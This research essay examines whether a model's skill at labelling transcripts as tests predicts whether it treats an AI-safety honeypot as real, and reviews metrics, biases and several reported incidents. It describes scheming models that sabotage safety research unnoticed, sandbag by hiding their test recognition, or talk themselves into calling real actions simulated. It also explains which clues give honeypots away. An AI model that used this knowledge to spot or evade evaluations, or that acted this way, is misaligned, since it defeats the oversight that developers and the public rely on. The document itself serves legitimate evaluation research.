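# Does skill at labelling transcripts predict whether an AI model treats a honeypot as real?

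## Honeypots, transcript labelling and the inference between them

In AI safety testing, a honeypot is a scenario that offers an AI model an apparently real and unwatched opportunity to misbehave. Evaluators use honeypots to look for misalignment, meaning goals that the developers did not intend and that a model might hide while it expects someone to be watching. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe typical temptations for a model, such as the chance to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to an outside server, reduce the oversight of its work or manipulate its training data. They wanted honeypot results to support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

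A honeypot result means little if the model thought it was being tested. Evaluators often check how believable their scenarios are by showing a model transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. Whether a model's skill at this task predicts how it treats a particular honeypot, when nobody asks it if the scenario is a test, is an empirical question.

### A coding agent and a safety experiment

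Suppose an AI company uses a model as a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. An engineer asks the agent to tidy the scripts for an experiment on making the company's next model less likely to resist shutdown. The agent learns from a configuration file that logging for this directory stopped months ago and that nobody reviews changes to the script that selects the training examples. It could drop the most important examples by deleting one line. The experiment would then fail, and the team would conclude that the method does not work, with no evidence that the agent was responsible.

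In the honeypot version, the evaluators wrote the files, a second AI model plays the engineer, and the commands run on a simulated machine that records everything. The evaluators catch a serious fault without any real damage if the agent deletes the line, and they record a run with no fault if it tidies the scripts and reports back.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios close to this one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them tasks they could deliberately do badly, such as generating training data or summarising experimental results. An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers found no sabotage in the flagged runs they read. Souly and colleagues did not declare the models safe. A model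 might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, and it may not be that confident in a simulated laboratory.

How much a clean run, one without tampering, tells evaluators depends on how likely the model is to treat the honeypot as real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators begin with a 20% suspicion that a model is misaligned. A misaligned model tampers in 80% of the runs it treats as real and in none it takes for a test, while an aligned model never tampers. If the model treats the honeypot as real in 90% of runs, a misaligned model produces a clean run 28% of the time, so one clean run cuts the suspicion from 20% to about 6.5%. If the model treats it as real in only 10% of runs, a misaligned model produces a clean run 92% of the time, and one clean run cuts the suspicion only to about 19%. In general, a clean run multiplies the odds of alignment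 by 1/(1 − *qd*), where *q* is the chance that the model treats the scenario as real and *d* is the chance that a misaligned model tampers when it does. As *q* approaches zero, this factor approaches one and the run provides almost no evidence. Repeating the run helps only if the model's judgement of the scenario varies between runs, because a misaligned model that recognises the test every time will never tamper.

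Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), found that anti-scheming training made OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misbehave less in its tests. The training also raised the share of runs in which the models reasoned explicitly about being under evaluation, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Apollo accepts that the models' awareness of their situation could explain part of the drop in misbehaviour. The shares are small, but they count only suspicions the models wrote out.

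A failed test can also be misleading if the model didn't believe the scenario was real. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly precisely because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. One remedy is to make the setting less artificial. *AutoHoney* describes an automated pipeline that places honeypots in production codebases, where a model might, for instance, sabotage an oversight mechanism and disguise the change as routine refactoring. Even there, evaluators need some way to find out whether the model believed the scenario was real.

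### From labels to believability

Researchers usually measure whether a model can tell evaluation from deployment, meaning real use, through transcript classification. An evaluator gives the model the record of an interaction, with its messages, commands and outputs, and asks which of the two it comes from. The model's answers over many transcripts of known origin provide a measure of its labelling skill, which the literature also calls prompted evaluation awareness. Unprompted evaluation awareness means recognising a test without being asked about it, whether or not the model mentions it.

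Evaluators infer from poor labelling that a scenario is believable. Li and colleagues treat the prompted score as an upper bound, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use even when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. Balesni and colleagues had already proposed using a labelling test to support the claim that a model cannot identify honeypots. Their example, from the Situational Awareness Dataset of Laine and colleagues, has 400 items, half from three benchmarks and half from real user conversations. Benchmark items differ greatly from a honeypot, so failure to label them correctly is at best indirect evidence of whether a model would believe the tampering scene.

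Souly and colleagues tested labelling on material closer to their own scenarios. They ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated environment and paired the resulting records with records of real coding work at the institute. Most models did worse than chance (50%) at picking the simulated record, and the best picked it in 62% of pairs. The researchers took this as evidence that the environment itself no longer contained many signs of a test.

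When a model labels transcripts well, evaluators infer that it probably did not believe the scenario was real. This inference is weaker than the one from poor labelling, because labelling skill sets only an upper bound on awareness, and a model with a high bound may never have considered the question while it worked. Li and colleagues therefore treat results from an easily recognisable benchmark as conditional, and hold that a safety case must allow for the possibility that models behaved differently than they would in deployment. The inference from poor labelling holds only if the questions draw out the model's full skill and the model answers honestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer honestly.

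The practice owes much to an attempt to build better honeypots. In early 2025 a team in MATS, a research training programme, published *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report on four weeks of work. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the main contributors to the 2024 safety-case proposal, supervised the team. The team assumed that a honeypot is useful only if the model believes it is realistic. They planned to create a set of honeypots that a model would believe were real, then write a protocol so that other evaluators could do the same.

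The team had no access to the internals of the leading models, so they measured belief by asking the models. They ran a scenario, added a question at the end about whether it was an evaluation, and averaged the answers over 162 wordings of the question. They compared these averages with their own ratings of how realistic 198 samples looked. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was about 0.6 on chat samples and 0.8 on agentic ones, where the model uses tools over many steps. The samples came from public benchmarks, the team's own chat histories and coding sessions. The team left honeypots for the next phase.

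These correlations show that models and people largely agree about which transcripts look like tests. They do not show whether a model took a scene to be real while working in it, though the team called the averaged answer the model's "realness-belief". The team warned that an explicit question is itself a clue and prompts reasoning that the model might not otherwise do. They wrote that less leading questions might come closer to the real situation but usually did worse as classifiers, and that their immediate aim was to elicit the models' ability to tell the scenarios apart. Explicit questions made sense for measuring that ability, but they moved the measurement away from what a model takes the scene to be when nobody asks, which is what matters in a honeypot.

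The project appears to have grown into the work of Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues describe as a dedicated labelling benchmark with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Labelling had started as a way to check honeypots and was now measured for its own sake, but whether a model's answer about a transcript shows what it believes during a run still needed testing.

### Predictive validity and the three links

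Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has terms for that missing test. Lin and Yao (2014), in *Predictive Validity*, define the criterion as the outcome a test is supposed to estimate, and the main variable of interest. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores forecast the criterion. An entrance examination, for example, has predictive validity if applicants who score higher go on to earn better grades. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) applies the idea to AI, with the example that chatbots with a stronger grasp of emotion should receive better user reviews. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to AI evaluation in general, where a score has predictive validity if it predicts performance in real deployment.

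For honeypots, the test is transcript classification, and the criterion is honeypot credibility, the degree to which a given model treats a honeypot as real without being asked about it. Saying that a model "believes" a scene is shorthand for this and makes no claim about whether models have beliefs as people do. Psychometricians usually call validity "predictive" only when they measure the criterion after the test, and "concurrent" when they measure both at the same time. Evaluators often collect labels after the run has ended, so "predict" here means to estimate a separate outcome, whichever came first.

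Credibility lies in the middle of a chain that runs from a model's abilities to its conduct. In the tampering scenario the chain has three links:

1. Being able to tell. When an evaluator asks, the model can distinguish the tampering scene from real work.
2. Believing at the time. While it tidies the scripts, and with nobody asking, the model treats the scene as a test.
3. Acting on the belief. The model leaves the line alone because it takes the scene for a test, and would have deleted it otherwise.

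A model that can recognise a test when asked to label a transcript may not notice one while it is working on a task. A model may also suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish the capability to tell evaluation from deployment from the propensity to consider the matter and act on it. They measure only the capability, because they consider methods for measuring propensity to be at an early stage.

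Whether models misbehave in a honeypot is a poor measure of its credibility, because a model can behave well for reasons other than suspicion. An aligned model behaves well even when it believes the scene is real. Balesni and colleagues add two reasons why a scheming model might do the same. It might judge that the opportunity is not worth the risk and wait, for example, for a message from other AI systems that signals coordination. Or it might act on good opportunities only very rarely, say once in 10,000. Such a model would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 fully convincing honeypots, but would misbehave about ten times in 100,000 real opportunities. Evaluators therefore need some other sign of credibility, such as the model's reasoning during the run or its internal activations.

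### What a labelling score can be about

Researchers often report labelling skill as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten differently worded questions about each of four transcripts.

| Transcript | True origin | "Evaluation" answers out of ten |
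|---|---|---|
| A | Evaluation | 9 |
| B | Evaluation | 4 |
| C | Deployment | 6 |
| D | Deployment | 2 |

Evaluation transcripts A and B can each be paired with deployment transcripts C and D, which makes four pairs. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. The model orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Li and colleagues found values between 0.76 and 0.89 for twelve models.

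The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.75 if leading questions add one "evaluation" answer to every row. Li and colleagues prefer it to a raw count for this reason. The same property limits what can be inferred from it about the model's beliefs. If the four scores were 3, 2, 1 and 0, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though the model would have answered "deployment" to most of the questions about every transcript.

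Either of the two evaluation transcripts, A or B, could be the tampering honeypot. If it is A, the model calls the honeypot a test nine times in ten. If it is B, the model finds the honeypot less test-like than a piece of real work. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases because it measures how well the model labels the whole set of transcripts, not how credible the model finds one scenario.

The choice of transcript set can change the result completely. Souly and colleagues found that models performed near chance on ordinary coding tasks, but the same models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes. The records of real use contained mostly less sensitive work, so a model could tell them from the scenarios by subject matter alone.

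Let *L*(*m*, *T*) be model *m*'s skill at labelling transcript set *T*, and let *C*(*m*, *s*) be how credible the model finds honeypot *s*. Does *L* predict *C*, and for which sets *T*? A single score per model could at most predict differences between models, such as a strong labeller finding the tampering scene less credible than a weak one does. It cannot predict which of two honeypots the same model will find more credible, because *L* is the same for both. Evaluators would need a separate score for each honeypot, which they can get by testing how well the model distinguishes that honeypot's transcripts from deployment transcripts. Even that score is based on answers the model gave because someone asked.

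## How labelling skill is measured

Researchers ask a model about a transcript in three ways. They add a question at the end, request a realism rating from 0 to 10, or show the transcript beside a real one and have the model pick out the test. Each method produces a different kind of score, and the same honeypot can score well on one and badly on another.

### A question after the transcript

In the first method, the evaluator loads a finished run into the model's context, as though the model had just taken part in it, and sends one more message asking whether the interaction was an evaluation. Researchers call the wording of this message a probe question. Because answers vary with the wording, they usually ask several probe questions and average the results. Li and colleagues record the answer to question *k* as *v*ₖ = 1 for "evaluation" and *v*ₖ = 0 for "deployment". For *K* questions about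 a transcript *τ*, the score is

P(eval)(*τ*) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_K) / *K*

P(eval) is the share of question wordings to which a model answers "evaluation". If it gives that answer to four of five questions about the tampering scene, P(eval) is 0.8. Despite the notation, this doesn't mean the model is 80% sure it saw a test.

The wordings also differ in subject. Some of Li and colleagues' questions concern the motive behind the interaction, others its origin, and others who benefits from the output. They asked GPT-5.4 these questions about transcripts from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model plays the user and invents the tool outputs for the model under test. GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" for 38% of the transcripts when asked about motive and for 90% when asked about naturalness. An average over such questions can be near the middle even when the model answers each one quite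 consistently.

In one of their transcripts, for example, the task was to build a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the instructions mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 also noticed it but called the task practical, on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too.

A comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes a trial of two prompt wordings on Anthropic's internal traffic from Claude Code, its coding agent. When asked whether the aim was to help a user or test the AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 samples real on all three attempts. The other six looked as if they might have been internal tests. The second wording, in which a "conversation auditor" wants help finding synthetic transcripts, produced many more false alarms, even on plainly ordinary work.

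The commenter gave the model each sample as a written record instead of adding the question as a further turn in the conversation. The worry was that a model questioned within the conversation might excuse harmful conduct by calling the scene fake, even if it had taken the scene to be real at the time. This is a serious concern for honeypots, because a model that has just deleted the line from the training script has a motive to say it knew this was a test. That answer would raise P(eval) in the runs that evaluators most need to interpret.

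### Ratings and pairwise choices

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested the other two methods on Petri audits of coding agents in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. For the rating, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a whole transcript and asked whether the transcript's main purpose was to help a real user or to test the AI. The scale ran from 0 (certainly an evaluation) to 10 (certainly real), the opposite direction to P(eval).

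A rating is meant to show how confident a model is about one scenario, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the model rates real work. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate real transcripts, the ratings fell into two clumps, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests. A rating of 1 for the tampering scene would therefore not prove that the model had found a flaw in the simulation.

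The pairwise method avoids the need for an absolute scale. The evaluator pairs one test transcript *t* with each of *N* deployment transcripts. The judge, which is the model doing the labelling, learns that one transcript in each pair comes from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user, and ranks the two by realism. If *w*ⱼ = 1 when the judge ranks the test as more realistic than deployment transcript *j*, and 0 otherwise, then

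realism win rate(*t*) = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_N) / *N*

The win rate is 0% if the judge always spots the test and about 50% if it cannot tell the two transcripts apart. The metric builds on an earlier pairwise test by Souly and colleagues, who randomised the order of the transcripts so that a preference for the first or second position would not distort the result.

When a judge's choices follow a single ranking, the average win rate equals 1 minus the AUROC. In the earlier table, evaluation transcripts A and B scored 9 and 4, and deployment transcripts C and D scored 6 and 2. A judge that chose by those scores would find A more test-like than both C and D, so A's win rate is 0%. B looks more real than C but less real than D, so its win rate is 50%. The average is 25%, and the AUROC is 0.75. The win rate has the advantage that an evaluator can calculate it for a single scenario, as the share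 of real transcripts that look more like tests than the honeypot does.

In the pairwise comparison, the judge is told that one of the two transcripts is a test and only has to choose which. The result cannot show whether the model would have judged either transcript suspicious without being told. A 50% win rate could come from a model that judges both scenes believable or from one that judges both suspicious.

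Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to find out whether better materials make audits more realistic. They ran five scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a user asked the target model to fix failing code without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass with an honest fix. The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

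They also compared the methods on these transcripts. On average, the win rate, the rating and the amount of suspicion the target model wrote out all indicated more realism. Across individual transcripts, the win rate varied smoothly, while the ratings clustered around a few values with large jumps between them. They consider this smoothness an advantage and found the win rate the most useful metric for making gradual improvements. The win rate is smoother partly because it averages 25 or 30 separate choices, while a rating is a single number on an eleven-point scale. A smooth score is convenient for an evaluator who is adjusting a scenario, but smoothness is not evidence that the score matches what the model took the scene to be.

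Souly and colleagues applied both pairwise choices and questions after the transcript, and the two methods largely agreed on both the ordinary tasks and the sabotage scenarios. However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that black-box methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, disagreed on a shared set of transcripts. Two methods can label the same number of transcripts correctly and still give opposite answers about the particular honeypot transcript an evaluator cares about.

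### What the win rate depends on

The real transcripts in the comparison affect the win rate as much as the honeypot does. Kissane and colleagues used two sets of real transcripts. One held 25 Claude Code sessions from the first author's own work, which involved lower stakes than a typical audit. The other held ten coding sessions, ten harmful requests and ten conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The harmful requests and the conversations with these users came from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

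Against the mixed set, a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown had a win rate near 0%, even with real materials. A more detailed and plausible story raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%, because the story itself looked like a test. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked the harmful ones as less realistic than the benign ones.

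A target of 50% is wrong for a high-stakes honeypot, because even a real opportunity to sabotage safety research is unusual and might lose most of its comparisons with everyday coding. The honeypot should be compared with real transcripts of similar stakes, but those are scarce.

Win rates also depend on the judge. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of the bias against harmful transcripts. In another check, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they detected the same audits, but which of the two had been the target made little difference. One judge's win rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how another model would label the honeypot.

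*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using a fresh instance of the target model as the judge. Ordinary Petri audits won 14% of pairs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. When the target model also criticised each of the auditor's moves and chose the most realistic version, the win rates rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%, so every target still identified the test in most pairs. Because the same model guided every move and judged the finished audits, the gains may partly reflect tailoring to that model's idea of realism.

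### EvalDetectBench

Pairwise scores suit the assessment of single scenarios. To compare models, Li and colleagues return to questions after the transcript and compute an AUROC for each model over a large collection. Their benchmark has 746 trajectories, or records of runs:

| | Agentic | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 98 | 315 | 413 |
| Deployment | 145 | 188 | 333 |

The evaluation transcripts come from 29 benchmarks, including software engineering tasks, cybersecurity exercises, graduate-level science questions and 20 scheming scenarios. The deployment transcripts draw heavily on coding sessions that users have published, along with public chats. They also include 13 records in which operators had flagged an agent's misbehaviour, and 20 conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. A model could reasonably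 label those 20 conversations as tests, but the benchmark counts that label as an error.

Twelve models act as judges: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from Google and four open-weight models from other developers. For the agentic evaluations, each judge labels transcripts of its own runs, because a saved transcript from another model might differ in ways unrelated to testing.

For each judge, Li and colleagues first set aside 20% of the transcripts, keeping the balance between evaluation and deployment and between chat and agentic work. On these transcripts they try every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20, and keep the one with the highest AUROC. They then put the chosen questions to the judge, average the answers into P(eval) for each transcript and compute the AUROC. Seventeen of the 20 questions in the pool mention testing or real use directly. The other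 three are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone.

The scores range from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family, and the open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

Choosing questions separately for each model corrects a bias in earlier work. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues picked five of 28 questions based on cost and performance with GPT-4.1, then used the same five for every model. This fixed set understated some judges' AUROC by up to 0.08. The gap between the best and worst judge is only 0.13, so an error of this size could make a strong labeller look average. Evaluators who take poor labelling as a sign that a honeypot is believable could then be too confident that the model was fooled.

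The bias varied across six leading models, three of which gained nothing from their own questions. No question appeared in all six models' chosen sets. The question about who benefits from the interaction appeared in five, but it did no better than chance with GPT-5.4.

A search over 20 questions covers 21,699 combinations, and some will do well on a small sample by luck. Li and colleagues therefore tested the selection on transcripts not used to make it, with four models. Once the sets had at least three or four questions, the chosen sets matched or beat the fixed set for three of the models and stayed close to it for GPT-5.4. The gains levelled off at around five to seven questions. These results support the method for this kind of collection, but the questions that best separate benchmark items from everyday chats may not be the best for drawing out recognition of a tampering scene.

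### Who wrote the real transcripts

The second bias comes from the deployment transcripts, which most researchers take from whatever mixture of models the public used. To see whether this matters, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions written by six models and had all six judge every session, with about 50 samples for each pairing of writer and judge. None of the sessions was a test, so the judgments should not have depended on which model wrote the session.

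Which model wrote a session made a clear difference, explaining 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Those sessions had an average P(eval) of 0.410, compared with 0.527 for sessions by GPT models and 0.603 for sessions by Gemini models. Judges showed little favour for sessions by models from their own family.

The likely cause is writing style. Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message, then compared judgements made with the original model's reply to judgements made with a reply the judge had written itself. Without the original replies, the spread between writers shrank from 0.147 to 0.096 and their order changed. The requests from Claude's users turned out to look the most like tests, which Claude's way of answering had hidden.

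The effect could mislead evaluators in either direction. If the honeypot transcripts come from a model whose style looks like deployment and the real ones come from a model whose style doesn't, the honeypot will seem more believable than it is. Souly and colleagues had each judge assess its own simulated runs, but all their real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every other judge, the simulated and real transcripts therefore also differed in which model wrote them.

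Li and colleagues found that having the judge rewrite the last messages of a real transcript left the bias in place, even when nine messages were replaced. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family where these exist, and offer a statistical correction where they don't. They group the deployment transcripts by model family and type of interaction, standardise the scores within each group, and rescale them to the average and spread of the judge's own family. The final score is 90% the original score and 10% the adjusted one. The correction raised AUROC by a further 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it close to the figure from same-family transcripts alone. The published AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction.

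### Benchmark format and real purpose

A more basic problem is that a model could score well by telling two formats apart, without understanding why someone sent the prompt. Most evaluation transcripts in these collections look like benchmarks, with multiple-choice options or rigid templates, while most deployment transcripts look like conversation.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset to separate a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) from its format (benchmark or casual). It includes all four combinations. Deployment prompts in benchmark format are unusual, so she had a language model create them by rewriting real user requests. The casual evaluation prompts are opening lines from a dialogue benchmark.

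She trained linear probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than questioning the model. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn to detect a property from a model's activations. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark items and casual requests, and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classed as evaluation.

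| Purpose | Format | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect format. It flagged nearly all the rewritten user requests and missed every casual evaluation prompt. A formal, academic tone alone had almost no effect, so the layout was responsible. The second probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the groups regardless of layout. Whether this information concerns purpose is less certain, because Devbunova tested the second probe on new prompts from the same four sources, and a probe could do well by recognising the sources.

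*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used her dataset to test prompted labelling in open-weight models. Gemma2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508, about chance, on the crossed dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, and the best result of any model on the crossed dataset was 0.622. Across the models, skill on the ordinary transcripts did not correlate significantly with skill on the crossed prompts.

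Format may not explain the whole drop, because one dataset has conversations and the other has short single prompts, which offer fewer clues of any kind. The clearest evidence that format matters comes from the results for each group. Gemma and Llama were right on more than 90% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts and on almost none of the benchmark-style deployment prompts, because they labelled both groups as evaluations. A person who saw a user's request rewritten as a four-option quiz question would probably call it a test too, and that answer is wrong only because the prompt began as a real request. Nayan and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may rely less on layout.

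Honeypots rarely contain multiple-choice questions, but other clues can reveal that they are tests. Kissane and colleagues examined why a judge had correctly identified audits, and found that its reasons included environments that were "too clean". A model might pick out the tampering scene because its files are tidy, or because the scene offers a suspiciously convenient chance to do harm. These clues need separate treatment because evaluators can make the files messier, but a scene with no chance to do harm is no longer a honeypot. A crossed design would need transcripts with and without a sabotage opportunity, from both evaluations and real use. Souly and colleagues had three of these four combinations, and lacked only real-use transcripts with a sabotage opportunity.

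### Priming

Explicitly asking a model whether a transcript is an evaluation hints that it might be one, which is known as priming. Priming can raise P(eval) for every transcript, including a honeypot that the model would not otherwise have suspected.

Li and colleagues point out that AUROC guards only against priming that affects all transcripts alike. Suppose a leading question adds three "evaluation" answers to transcript D in the earlier table, an ambiguous piece of real work, and none to the others. D's score rises from 2 to 5, passing B's 4, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Priming that affects all transcripts equally can also lower the AUROC once scores reach the top of the scale. Four extra "evaluation" answers per transcript would leave A and C tied at ten out of ten, and the AUROC would drop to 0.625.

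Evidence from open-weight models suggests that priming is indeed uneven. Nayan and colleagues told models they were being tested by adding a statement to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. A uniform effect would have left AUROC unchanged, but it fell in 21 of 35 models and rose in 14. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.102 for Phi-4 to a gain of 0.077 for Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the small changes may be noise, and an outright statement is a stronger cue than a question, but we still cannot assume that priming shifts AUROC in a particular direction.

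Li and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the uneven part of priming would require a question that does not prime the model, and their method cannot provide one. Indirect questions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they still draw the model's attention to how natural the scene is. AUROC also doesn't help interpret a single raw score. If P(eval) for the tampering scene is 0.8, we can't tell from that number how much of it is due to the question.

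### Dishonest answers

A model might also recognise a test and deny it. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A scheming model would have a motive to sandbag, because evaluators who believe it cannot recognise their honeypots will trust its good behaviour in them more.

AUROC does not prevent a model from hiding its labelling skill. A model that answers "deployment" to every question gives every transcript the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as that of a model that cannot tell tests from real use. Better wording helps when a model has the skill but needs the right question to show it, but a model that intends to hide the skill can do so under any wording.

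Selective lying would be harder to notice. Suppose a model labels benchmark items and user chats honestly, and lies only about scenes that offer it a chance to cause harm. Its general labelling score would be high, which would suggest that the questions work and the model answers them truthfully. Its P(eval) for the tampering scene would be low. An honest model that found the honeypot convincing would produce the same two numbers.

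## How to tell whether a model treats a honeypot as real

To tell the lying model from the convinced one, evaluators need evidence of whether the model, while working, thought the tampering scene was real. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why such evidence is hard to get. Neither the model's answer when asked nor the source of the transcript shows what the model had recognised earlier. A real conversation can look like a test, because members of the public sometimes try out jailbreaks on a chatbot, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request.

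Some security tests in 2026 showed the problem with source labels. Anthropic gave Claude models hacking exercises and told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the production systems of three real organisations. These transcripts are evaluations by source, but we can't tell from that label whether the models believed the prompt, which described a simulation, or the evidence in the environment that the systems were real.

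Even a close reading of the runs may not show whether a model believed the situation was real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI reviewed the runs with automated scans and expert reading, but its *Incident Report* concludes that the institute cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

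A model can change its mind during a run, so it matters when its belief is measured. Donnelly and colleagues write *E* = 1 at a given step if the model recognises the test at that step, and *E* = 0 if it does not. For a honeypot, the relevant value is *E* at the step where the model makes its decision. Suppose the model deletes the line from the training script at step 20 and first suspects a test at step 35. The honeypot was credible when the model deleted the line, but an evaluator who asked only after the run would record the model as suspicious.

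### Suspicion in the model's own words

Researchers usually look for verbalised awareness. A second model, the judge, reads the reasoning and outputs of the model under test and flags statements that the situation is a test. Souly and colleagues scanned their sabotage runs this way and had people review the flagged transcripts. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gives the wording of a scanner that answers YES if the model is convinced it is in a test, UNSURE if it has considered the possibility and NO if it shows no sign of suspicion. UNSURE is useful for honeypots because a model that is only half convinced may still decide that deleting the line is too risky.

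The scanner looks for words such as "scenario", "test" and "simulation", which also turn up in ordinary work, as when a coding agent runs tests. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, warn their judges about several kinds of false alarm, including moral deliberation, the suspicion that a colleague is testing the agent, and figures of speech such as "a test of my judgement".

Donnelly and colleagues checked their judge against a human reader on 50 reasoning traces. In 47 of them, the two agreed on whether the model had voiced any awareness of a test. For suspicions about the user's purpose, the kind a honeypot is likely to arouse, the reader confirmed 14 of the judge's 18 flags. The reader also agreed with the judge on all 15 traces in which it had found nothing, but this check cannot detect suspicions that the model did not write down.

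The main weakness of this measure is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a newer model mentions tests less often than its predecessor, it may recognise fewer of them or may just write about them less. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests spontaneously less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising them when asked. The measure also requires access to a model's raw reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold. Taraz and colleagues could read the reasoning of the open-weight models they tested but not of the closed ones.

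A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what it believes. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to Fortune (2026), it reasoned at one point that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates. The model could have made an honest mistake, or it could have settled on the interpretation that let it finish the task.

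Taraz and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning about honesty. Their agents often wrote down evidence against a claim, argued the doubt away and then made the claim. A model's claim that the tampering scene is fake could also be an excuse, even when nobody has asked for one, but a judge would still count it as recognition of the test. Donnelly and colleagues treat the rate of verbalised awareness as a lower bound on true awareness, but that holds only if the suspicions models write down are sincere.

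### Belief in the details of the scene

A "test" flag does not show which part of the scene the model doubted. Taraz and colleagues designed a more detailed scan for a simulated company in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. One judge picks out the agents whose reasoning goes outside the story. Another sorts each relevant sentence in those agents' reasoning by subject: the scene as a whole, its purpose, its mechanics, or whether the people in it are real. A final check discards sentences about things that exist inside the story, such as colleagues' AI assistants.

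An agent counts as suspecting an evaluation if it treats the situation, the people or the data as constructed. If it notices only that the clock moves forward with each tool call, Taraz and colleagues class it as aware of a simulation but not of an evaluation.

The distinction would be useful in the tampering scene. Companies run coding agents on isolated machines, so a model could notice that its machine is isolated and still take the engineer and the experiment to be real. A model that doubts whether logging has stopped, however, no longer believes it is unwatched. A scan that counts both as suspicion of a test would mislead evaluators about what to fix.

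*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes repairs of this kind to a simulated habitat in which agents look after a crew. In early trials, agents reported that equipment readings were zero, that timestamps counted up from the start of the simulation, and that names looked like placeholders. One agent read files outside its workspace, found the attack labelled as test material and refused it. The researchers then ran the simulated plant for 24 hours before each trial and replaced the timestamps and names. The agents stopped calling the environment a simulation in their written reports, but the researchers say this cannot guarantee that an agent takes the habitat to be real. The agents may only have run out of flaws to report.

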